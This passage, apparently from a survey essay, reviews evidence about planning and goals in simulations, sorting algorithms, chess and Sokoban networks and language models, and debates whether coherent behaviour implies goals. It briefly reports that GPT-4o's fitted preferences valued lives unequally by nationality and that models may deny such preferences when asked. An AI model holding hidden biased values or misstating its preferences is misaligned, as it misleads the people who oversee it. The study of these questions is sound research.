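The integral covers every path that starts in X, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which sets the units.

A particle in a corridor of five cells shows how this works. It steps left or right at random, except that from an end cell it can only step inwards. Over two steps, its possible paths from an end cell have 1 bit of variety, because only the second step is open. The figure is 1.5 bits from the next cell and 2 bits from the middle cell, so the force pushes the particle towards the middle. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's first simulation, a particle in a box moved to the centre.

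Their second simulation had a pole hanging from a cart. The force acted only on the cart, yet the cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced. They explain that an upright pole can reach any other angle with little effort, so more futures are open to it. The cart did this only when the force was strong enough to lift the pole and τ was longer than the time the pole needs to swing through a semicircle.

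They based another simulation on experiments with chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for an animal, and a small disc lay outside a tube too narrow for the large one. A third disc was stuck inside the tube. The large disc knocked the small one into the tube, which freed the third disc for the large one to push around. In a final puzzle, two discs in separate compartments pulled on opposite ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross later wrote in Edge's *Intelligence As a Property* that upright walking, tool use and cooperation are side effects of a process that maximizes future freedom of action.

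The main objection is that something has to compute those futures. A stretched rubber band pulls back because its molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, and random jostling takes them there without anything having to survey the arrangements. But the force on the cart at any moment depends on what could happen over the coming seconds, and most of those futures never occur. If someone put a wall where the pole was about to swing, the force would change before the pole got there. Fermat's principle also seemed to require that light have information about its destination, until Huygens's wave theory explained the path without it. Wissner-Gross and Freer give no comparable mechanism for their force.

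In the simulations, a computer program estimated the force. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might estimate it by sampling futures "generated from learned models of their world", which is very close to the definition of planning used here. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) likewise reports that the system must predict future histories very quickly. The simulations therefore show what a planner might do if its aim were to keep its options open, but they don't show planning arising from matter that has no model. People also chose the quantity the software maximizes, the strength of the force and how far ahead it predicts, although Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that the software determines its own objective.

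The calculation itself is also in doubt. Suppose that a particle pushed against the end of the corridor stays put instead of stepping inwards. Every step then has two equally likely results from every cell, so the variety is 2 bits everywhere and the force disappears. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, proved more generally that the force is zero if time advances in steps, the random pushes are equally strong everywhere and objects bounce off walls elastically. He says that these conditions hold in the published examples, so the formula can't explain the centred particle or the balanced pole. The proof might not cover the tool and cooperation puzzles if the calculation leaves some of the moving parts unobserved. In continuous time, the path entropy becomes infinite, and making it finite requires a reference motion that the original paper doesn't specify.

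### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for detours in a much simpler system. They gave each number in a list, or "cell", its own copy of a rule, whereas normally a single program sorts the list by comparing and moving its entries. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. In their version of insertion sort, a cell swaps only to the left, and only once the cells to its left are in order. They also "froze" some cells, which then didn't move even when the rule required it.

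They measured progress by Sortedness, the percentage of cells that are larger than the cell to their left (the first cell always counts). Sometimes it fell before rising further, and they called this delayed gratification. They scored it as

(later rise − earlier fall) / earlier fall.

Random wandering could also produce such dips, so the researchers checked whether obstacles made the score rise. Each average in the table comes from 100 runs.

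| Frozen cells | Bubble sort | Insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

A third method, selection sort, showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to obstacles, and they relate this to William James's contrast between magnets and Romeo. They regard such behaviour as the beginnings of minimal agency.

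There is a simpler explanation for the dips. Start with the numbers 2, 4, 1, 3 and let the cells follow the bubble rule.

| Arrangement | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so the delayed gratification score is 1. But the last column, which counts all pairs in the wrong order, not just neighbours, falls at every step. It always does, because when two neighbours in the wrong order swap, their own pair becomes correct and no other pair changes. Bubble sort and insertion sort use only such swaps, so neither ever goes backwards by this measure, with or without frozen cells. Like the siphon, they seem to move away from their goal only because we are measuring the wrong quantity.

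The example doesn't explain why the score rises with the number of frozen cells. Frozen cells change which swaps happen and in what order, which can change the dips in Sortedness. Foresight can't be the reason, because Zhang and colleagues say the cells have no step for detecting a cell that fails to move, or even for checking whether their own actions worked.

It is also not very surprising that the numbers get sorted without a central program. *Emerge-Sort* (2008) had already found that repeated local comparisons and swaps can sort a list even when nobody specifies in advance which end should have the small numbers. Zhang and colleagues' more interesting result is that the sorting is robust to frozen cells. When other cells could still push a frozen cell along, bubble sort with one frozen cell finished with no errors on average, and all three distributed methods tolerated frozen cells better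 than their ordinary versions. This robustness is an advantage, but it doesn't require a model of consequences.

### The rook that hasn't moved yet

In one chess puzzle, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn captures it, and then checkmates with a rook. Losing the knight makes White's position worse by any simple count of the pieces. A player could find the knight move by looking ahead, but a neural network that had seen many similar sacrifices might play it because the position resembles those examples, without looking ahead.

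In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero to find out whether it had learned to look ahead. The full program searches through many continuations, but they used only the network, which suggests a move after a single pass. Even without the search, it has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. From 900,000 puzzles, they selected about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

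The network keeps separate internal values for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the team made a slightly altered position in which the knight move, for example, was no longer good, although the weaker network's output hardly changed. They then copied the values for one square from the altered position into the network's calculation for the original position. If the network's answer changed, it had depended on information in those values.

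In the middle of the calculation, the square where the rook would land on the third move (counting Black's reply as the second) was unusually important. Replacing its values reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the square they had altered and the destination of the first move, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

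The team also found a component that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. In over 10 per cent of puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers, was enough to cut the probability of the right move from, for example, 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a simple program to read the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when it read from a network with random weights.

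This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, and they picked puzzles that make look-ahead likely. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reported that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, although this varies a great deal from position to position.

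A network can also look ahead and still play a different move from the one it found. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network had "forgotten", to see whether look-ahead had failed or been overridden. The subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", gives the answer. In such cases, we would be wrong to infer from the move that the network hadn't looked ahead.

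### Rewriting a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to solve four-box puzzles on an eight-by-eight grid. Its designers hadn't built in any model of the game, and it learned only from rewards.

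Under the study's definition, a planner forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To find the network's plans, the researchers trained simple programs to read two facts about each square of the board from its internal values: whether the player would later step onto the square and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Across the whole board, these predictions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The network built several routes at a time, working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

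The team then tried to change the plans. They designed 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which one box could. By default, the network took the short route. The team changed the network's internal values so that they marked the squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route with a direction along it. They counted a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size in random directions.

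| Part of the network changed | Player's route: plan / random | Box's route: plan / random |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 95% / 34% | 56% / 32% |
| Layer 2 | 90% / 30% | 73% / 31% |
| Layer 3 | 99% / 28% | 81% / 4% |

So the network uses the routes that the researchers read from it. This is stronger evidence than reading alone would give, since a network may contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour.

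The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker. It consists mainly of examples in which the network first represents an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one. Tests with extra thinking time provide some support. When the researchers made the player stand still for five turns, the network's plans matched its later actions more closely. During training, the network began to solve more puzzles when given this extra time at about the stage when its plans became readable. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent could learn to plan in any environment.

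### What a competent agent must know

The Sokoban network had no built-in model, which leaves open whether an agent could do equally well without learning one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representations because the world is its own best model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent must, in one sense, have a model.

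Their theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent sees the whole state and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability. A goal can consist of several sub-goals that the agent has to reach in order, and the number of these is the goal's depth. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Someone who observes how it acts when given different goals can then work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

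√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. A robot succeeds if it presses a red button and the door then opens on at most k of the next 100 pushes, or if it presses a blue button and the door opens on more than k. A competent robot will press blue if k is well below 70 and red if k is well above it. By trying different values of k and seeing where the robot switches, we can estimate how often the door opens, even if the robot can't answer questions about doors.

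If the robot always has at least 90 per cent of the best possible chance, the maximum error for this door is 0.23 at a depth of 10, 0.07 at a depth of 100, and 0.02 at a depth of 1,000. Depth can also make up for poor performance. An agent that has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success at goals 1,000 steps deep must still have the probability right to within about 0.06.

At a depth of 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no limit. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a separate theorem about agents that look only one step ahead. Even if such an agent is perfect at goals it must reach with its next action, its behaviour doesn't reveal any useful limits on the probabilities. If pushing the door works 70 per cent of the time and kicking it works 40 per cent, the best single action is to push, and the same is true if the figures are 7 and 4 per cent. The agent only has to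 know which action is more likely to work, not how likely it is, so it can succeed without a model, though it may still have one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to environments with randomness. Both theorems show that a competent agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, and that someone could extract it, but they don't show that the agent plans. A table listing the right action for every state and goal would contain the same information, and looking up an entry doesn't involve comparing sequences of steps. To find out whether an agent plans, researchers have to look at how it produces its actions, as Bush and colleagues did.

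### Rabbit or habit

Because language models write one word at a time, a rhyming poem is a natural place to look for planning. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known experiment, which researchers at Anthropic reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended "had to grab it". The model could improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

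By default, the model's second line ended "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the internal features associated with "rabbit", the line ended "a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, which suggests that the model had chosen the ending in advance and then picked the other words to fit it.

Later work separates these two steps. Forward planning means representing the rhyme before starting the line, and backward planning means using that rhyme to choose the words leading up to it. Full planning requires both. For example, a model that has settled on "rabbit" might pass over a more likely next word because "rabbit" wouldn't fit after that word, a small case of accepting something worse now for a better result later.

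*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of both steps in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. It also finds both steps in question answering, where a model may write "an" because its upcoming answer begins with a vowel.

Other replications have been less successful. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested the Qwen-3 models by weakening the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and adding those for another. Models with 8 to 14 billion weights did switch to the new rhyme, so they pass the forward part. But with the new rhyme added, they were just as likely to produce it after the words of the original line as after the words they had written for the new one, so the new wording did not help them reach it. Unaltered models returned to the original rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time after the new words, compared with nearly always after the old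 ones, which hints at some adjustment.

Larger models seem more likely to carry information about a coming rhyme before they reach it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple programs to read the rhyme from models' internal values. The programs did much better at the line break than at later points in the second line, and the information became readable only as models got larger. These results show that the information is present, but the model might not use it until the last word.

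*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for such use in smaller open models and didn't find it. Across 444 pairs and 8,640 lines, changes at the line break never redirected the rhyme, but the same changes did when made just before the rhyming word. The paper concludes that these models select the rhyme only when they output it. It suggests that planning may begin somewhere between 2.6 billion weights and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but this is hard to reconcile with the evidence in *What's the plan?* from models with only 1 billion. The small models might also store plans in a form that the method can't detect. Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems.

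Plans may also be unusually easy to find in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) could not apply the same approach to computer code or cooking, because the small models it studied had no clear groups of features for those subjects as they do for rhyming sounds. Models may still plan in those subjects by other means. All these experiments concern what happens inside a network while it writes a line or a short answer. A model that first writes out several possible approaches, predicts how each would turn out and then follows the best one can plan in its text, even if it chooses each word without planning ahead.

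## Does coherent behaviour show that a system has a goal?

The experiments with rhymes and Sokoban looked for plans inside a network. Usually, though, people see only what a system does or writes, and if that is coherent, they tend to assume the system has a goal. Whether this follows depends on the kind of coherence.

Preferences are coherent if they don't contradict one another, while a text is coherent if its sentences fit together, so that the pronouns refer to something and the ending follows from what came before. A text can be coherent even if the preferences it describes are not, as in a novel about a man who never knows what he wants. A pendulum has no preferences and produces no text. Its swings fit together only because the same law governs all of them. Everything that obeys a law has this regularity, including a tumbling die, so regularity alone is not evidence of a goal.

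### Thirty cents for a cup of tea

The standard account of coherent preferences comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s studied choices between lotteries. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. They assumed four things about the person choosing:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
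- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: her preference between two lotteries stays the same if both are mixed in equal proportion with a third.

They proved that someone's preferences meet these conditions exactly when we can give each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, such that she finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M if and only if

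Σ p(x) u(x) ≥ Σ q(x) u(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x in L and M. Each sum is an expected utility, so she chooses as if she were maximizing it.

Suppose Anna likes tea best, then coffee, then cocoa. We can assign utilities u(tea) = 1 and u(cocoa) = 0. If she is indifferent between getting coffee for sure and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of cocoa, u(coffee) must be 0.7. We can now predict choices we haven't seen. An even chance of tea or coffee has an expected utility of 0.85, and an 80 per cent chance of tea with a 20 per cent chance of cocoa has an expected utility of 0.8, so she should take the first.

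Suppose instead that she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay 10 cents to swap any drink for one she prefers. She starts with tea. A trader sells her cocoa for the tea and 10 cents, then coffee for the cocoa and 10 cents, then tea for the coffee and 10 cents. She is back to tea with 30 cents less, and the trader can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utilities fit her preferences, because u(tea) would have to be greater than itself.

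### A utility function for a rock

The trader has exploited Anna only if she cares about nothing but her drink and her money. If she enjoys swapping drinks, an evening with three swaps may be worth 30 cents more to her than an evening with none, and her preferences between whole evenings may contain no cycle.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showed how far one can take this. Let h be everything that has happened up to some moment, and let a be what a system does next. Define

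U(h, a) = 1 if this system would do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaved differently would score less, so the system maximizes U. The construction also works for a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with A, and a rock. If the rock lies still for a hundred seconds, it scores 100, and if it had moved during one of those seconds, it would have scored 99.

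*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out an even simpler solution, to give every outcome a reward of zero so that any behaviour maximizes reward. Both constructions resemble the earlier trick of deriving any law of change by minimizing a quantity chosen to fit it.

Shah was criticizing the argument that an AI much cleverer than we are would be dangerous because it would make no mistakes we could exploit, so it would look to us like a maximizer of expected utility, and such maximizers pursue goals in dangerous ways. He accepts that the system would look like a maximizer, but the rock does too. When the options are whole histories and nothing is left to chance, transitivity is the only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions that still applies, and we can always satisfy it by ranking whatever happened above whatever didn't. Shah does think a system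 with an explicitly stored utility function would probably pursue goals, since a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down.

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez (2019) called the argument technically sound but incomplete. He argued that if expected utility is a *good* model of a system, not just a possible one, the system's behaviour will seem goal-directed to us. Shah's function is a bad model of the rock because we can't write the function down until we know what the rock will do.

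Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) offers a different reply. It accepts that coherence need not exclude any behaviour but argues that it can still make some behaviours more likely, just as a wet pavement makes rain more probable without ruling out a street-cleaning lorry. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that pressure to become coherent can act only on things that already have preferences, so it gives us no reason to expect any particular behaviour from a rock.

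Another reply is that training would remove preferences for going round in circles. If developers reward a system for results, time spent swapping tea for cocoa and back lowers its score. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to have preferences about results, but it comes from how they are trained, not from the theorem. Shah agrees that nobody would bother to build a superintelligent twitching robot.

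### Must incoherent agents lose?

The argument about advanced AI also assumes that any agent without a utility function is open to exploitation. Writers on AI safety often support this by citing "coherence theorems". They say these theorems show that an agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would never do worse and would certainly do better in some situation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked for these theorems and concludes in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none exist.

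Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, shows that a utility function can represent any preferences that meet the four conditions. It doesn't cover what happens to someone who violates them. That requires a separate argument, such as a money pump, and the one above works only against cyclic preferences. Completeness is the hardest condition to defend this way.

Suppose Lena owns a violin and can't rank it against a certain camera. She also can't rank the camera against the same violin with a scratch on it, though she prefers the violin without the scratch. No utilities fit these preferences, because if both violins had the same utility as the camera, they would have the same utility as each other. Lena might swap the violin for the camera, then the camera for the scratched violin, and end up worse off. But she can avoid this without ranking the camera against either violin, by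 refusing anything worse than what she has already given up.

One commenter thought the essay was wrong and that Thornley would need a better case against completeness and against other ways of constructing such pumps. Others object that he defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Thornley thinks the important question is whether advanced AI systems will satisfy the four conditions, and Lena's case is good evidence that avoiding losses doesn't require them to.

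Restricting what the utilities may apply to can also give a theorem with more content. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, considers a world without chance in which only the state at some final time has value. Suppose a robot can reach either the kitchen or the garden from anywhere in a house. If it always goes to the kitchen from the hall and to the garden from the stairs, it can't strictly prefer either as a place to end up. It might be indifferent between them, but then it isn't aiming at either. So some behaviour does count against a system having a goal, once we exclude utilities attached to the route and the zero reward that fits any behaviour.

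### When a goal is worth ascribing

Suppose a delivery robot works in an irregular town with 100 crossings, one of which has a bakery. Four streets lead from each crossing, so listing the robot's turn at each of the other 99 takes about 200 yes-or-no answers. But if every turn is on the shortest route to the bakery, we can identify the robot's destination with only about seven answers and work out the turns from a map. The goal specifies an outcome rather than a route, and it is much shorter than the list of turns it summarizes.

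Ascribing a goal to the rock does not shorten the description of its behaviour, because "it lies still" is already as short as "it has the goal of lying still". The same is true of the robot that twitches and the agent that likes the letter A, which is why we are not tempted to ascribe goals to them even though each is perfectly predictable.

The robot's arrival at the bakery might still be an accident of how someone programmed the 99 turns. We can test this by closing a street on its route. If the robot finds another way to the bakery, we could have predicted the detour from the goal but not from the list of turns. If it drives into the barrier, the list is the better description. A goal is also a poor description of a ball in a bowl. "It seeks the lowest point" is no shorter than "it rolls downhill", and only the second is still correct when a ridge blocks the ball's way.

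A thermostat is a borderline case of a system with a goal. It keeps the room at 20°C when someone opens a window, but not when someone replaces the heater with a cooler.

Coherence is therefore evidence of a goal when it concerns outcomes, when the goal describes the behaviour more briefly than a list of the actions would, and when the coherence persists in conditions that were not used to infer the goal. Even then, the goal might only be an as-if goal, one that predicts behaviour without describing the system's internal workings.

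### A kayak or less poverty

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for coherent preferences in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times and in both orders. They tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones.

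They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, each utility has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time.

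The fit improved steadily with model size on comparisons not used for fitting. The researchers also looked for cycles like Anna's among sets of three outcomes. If a model decided each pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of these sets would form a cycle, but in the largest models under 1 per cent did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, which is the theorem's substantive requirement.

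This description is compact, since 1,000 fitted numbers cover all 124,750 pairs of outcomes. GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when the researchers altered the wording, labels or language of the question, or put it in the middle of a long programming task. Some results were unwelcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, although a model may deny having any such preference when asked directly.

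A system can rank outcomes coherently without caring about them. A shop's price list, for example, ranks goods without cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models get larger, and they suspect that shared training text is the cause. A model could rank kayaks and poverty coherently because it has learned from text how people generally rank them, just as it has learned the capital of France.

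Another of their experiments makes this more plausible. They told a model to answer as particular American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The rankings for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. A network that can produce several rankings on request can hardly hold all of them as its own values. The ranking it gives without such instructions may be more deeply rooted, but a good fit alone doesn't show that it is.

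### Always pick A

The order of the options sometimes determines a language model's answer. GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between 3,000 dollars and a car, whichever came first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to favour "B" when it was uncertain.

Mazeika and colleagues think a model that has to pick a letter, and picks the same one in both orders, is indifferent between the options. When they raised the sum to 10,000 dollars, GPT-4o took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to 1,000, it took the car in both. Treating "always A" as an even split also made the utilities fit much better across many models. The example is persuasive, though it covers only cases where the two options are close. A single answer from a model may therefore reflect only which option came first.

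Averaging doesn't remove all the inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare every pair of items in four sets of 50, with four wordings and in both orders. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities was bigger, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

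The team tested whether random noise around a single ranking could explain such results. If it could, a model that picks A over B 60 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time would have to pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Nearly all combinations of model and task broke this rule by more than chance allows, and the violations remained when the team looked at one wording and one order at a time.

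The rule assumes that every item is equally noisy. Mazeika and colleagues' formula lets each outcome have its own variance, so choices based on a single ranking can still break the rule. If A and B have precise utilities and C has a very vague one, a model may pick A over B almost always but A over C only slightly more than half the time. The test therefore doesn't refute their kind of fit in general. But unequal variances can't explain the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because mean utilities can't form a cycle.

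Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws on several rankings, each coherent on its own. Suppose it ranks three options A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted new answers better than one with a single ranking. In the car dilemmas, fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers took the equivalent of nearly five rankings and fitting Gemma 4 31B's took only one, but Gemma's answers about the jokes took about three.

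They suggest that these rankings may be different systems of value, absorbed from millions of authors. But OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings to compare the populations of cities, a task that doesn't involve values. It more likely relied on several rough rules for guessing which city is bigger, and something similar may happen with jokes and runaway cars. The team claims only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings.

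Language models are also inconsistent when they estimate other people's preferences. Someone who would pay 30 euros for a lamp and 20 for a mug should pay 10 to exchange the mug for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that no single utility function reproduces the models' estimates of such sums.

### A prize for the best essay

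If a preference is part of a goal, it should affect what a system does, not only how it answers questions about its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time, but they were still only answering questions about their preferences.

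Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that had not been used for fitting. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking, depending on the version. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised.

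| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high / low | 51.2% |
| Urged to do its best / not urged | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" / "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome / no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The first figure is no different from chance. The others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The last one also shows that the models didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would pay for.

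This result doesn't prove that the models lack preferences. Developers train models to do well whatever is at stake, and a conscientious translator might likewise do equally good work for any client. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a related study from the same year, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave on donations and the requests they refused. Still, the result is strong evidence against treating a fitted utility function as a motive. The rankings concern outcomes and summarize a much longer list of choices, but in this case they didn't predict behaviour in a new kind of situation.

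### Who makes a text coherent?

Most people who credit a language model with aims do so because its text reads as if someone meant it, not because they have seen its preferences tested. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that this impression, like the text's apparent coherence, comes from the reader. People interpret words by keeping track of what the other person knows and intends, and they do this automatically, even when there is no other person. A language model, they argued, combines pieces of language according to how often those pieces occur together, with no intention to communicate and no model of the world or the reader.

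Readers certainly fill in a great deal. From "The vase broke. Anna had left the window open", they infer that the wind knocked the vase over. They also fill in the gaps in horoscopes, and a vague enough text can seem to fit almost anything.

But readers can't supply all of a text's coherence. If someone shuffles the steps of a proof, a generous reader can't make it a proof again. Computer programs are the clearest case, because a function call on line 400 has to match the function's definition on line 12, and the program won't run correctly just because a reader can tell what was meant. Language models now write long programs that work, so at least some of the fit between parts is in the text. Readers may be adding the idea that somebody meant something by it.

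The argument also claims that nothing in the model represents what the text is about or where it is going. Research on models' internals now suggests that this claim is too strong. Some models select a rhyme before they write the line that leads to it, and the model that Arghal and colleagues studied had an imprecise internal map of its maze. Mazeika and colleagues found that simple programs could read an outcome's utility from a model's internal values, and did so better in larger models. This is weaker evidence than the rhyme research because it comes only from reading those values.

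None of this evidence shows whether a model intends to communicate. A representation of "rabbit" that influences the choice of earlier words explains why the line is coherent, but a model could have that representation without intending to tell anyone anything.

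## Do the goals belong to the system or to the observer?

A stream flows around boulders and fills hollows until they overflow, as if it were trying to reach the bottom of the hill. The philosopher John Searle used running water as an example of "as-if" intentionality. Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something, as a wish for water is about water. Searle contrasted a thirsty person, who really wants a drink, with a lawn that we call thirsty, which has only as-if intentionality. He held that as-if intentionality is not intentionality at all, not even a weak kind. If we counted it as real, he argued, the stream would have a mind, and so would everything else that follows physical laws.

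Daniel Dennett, who coined "competence without comprehension", rejected this sharp division between real goals and figures of speech. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) quotes his account of two ways to predict what something will do. We take the physical stance when we work out its behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent, ask what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts.

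A falling stone seems to meet this standard, since "it wants to reach the ground" correctly predicts where the stone will end up. But the physical stance predicts this just as easily, and much more. Suppose someone throws a stone horizontally at 10 metres per second from a cliff 20 metres high. After t seconds its height is 20 − 5t² metres and its distance from the cliff is 10t metres, so it lands after 2 seconds, 20 metres out. The goal of reaching the ground doesn't predict this curve, because falling straight down would also achieve it. To predict the curve, we would have to add that the stone also wants to keep its horizontal speed and to fall 10 metres per second faster with each second, which would just restate Newton's law in terms of wants.

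Dennett can exclude the stream in the same way, so it isn't a counterexample to his view. He and Searle do disagree about a chess computer. Nobody could predict its next move by following the current through billions of transistors, but a good player can often predict it by assuming the computer wants to win. Dennett thinks that is enough to say it has the goal. Searle considers the goal as-if, because a successful prediction doesn't make anything matter to the computer. He tied real intentionality to consciousness, which is a separate question.

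Dennett also denied that goals therefore exist only in the observer's mind. In "Real Patterns", he argued that a pattern really exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by a complete list, even if that description makes a few mistakes. Suppose we say that a woman takes the 8:10 train on working days, and we are right 95 per cent of the time. If we add that she takes the 8:40 in the school holidays, the description is longer but right 99 per cent of the time. Both patterns are in her behaviour, and which one is more useful depends on what we want to know, but there is no pattern in which she usually takes the 6:30.

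### A triangle and four balloons

Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison between stances into a calculation. In their test, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and an observer judges from its moves whether it is an agent or a device.

A device follows a table that gives a move for each combination of its last move and whatever is now in front of it. With four possible moves and six kinds of cell, there are 24 combinations and nearly 3 × 10¹⁴ possible tables. An agent heads for one of the balloons by a shortest path. Both descriptions allow for some moves that don't fit. The observer starts with even odds and calculates

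P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed moves if the triangle is an agent, averaged over the four goals, and D is their probability if it is a device, averaged over the ways a device could behave.

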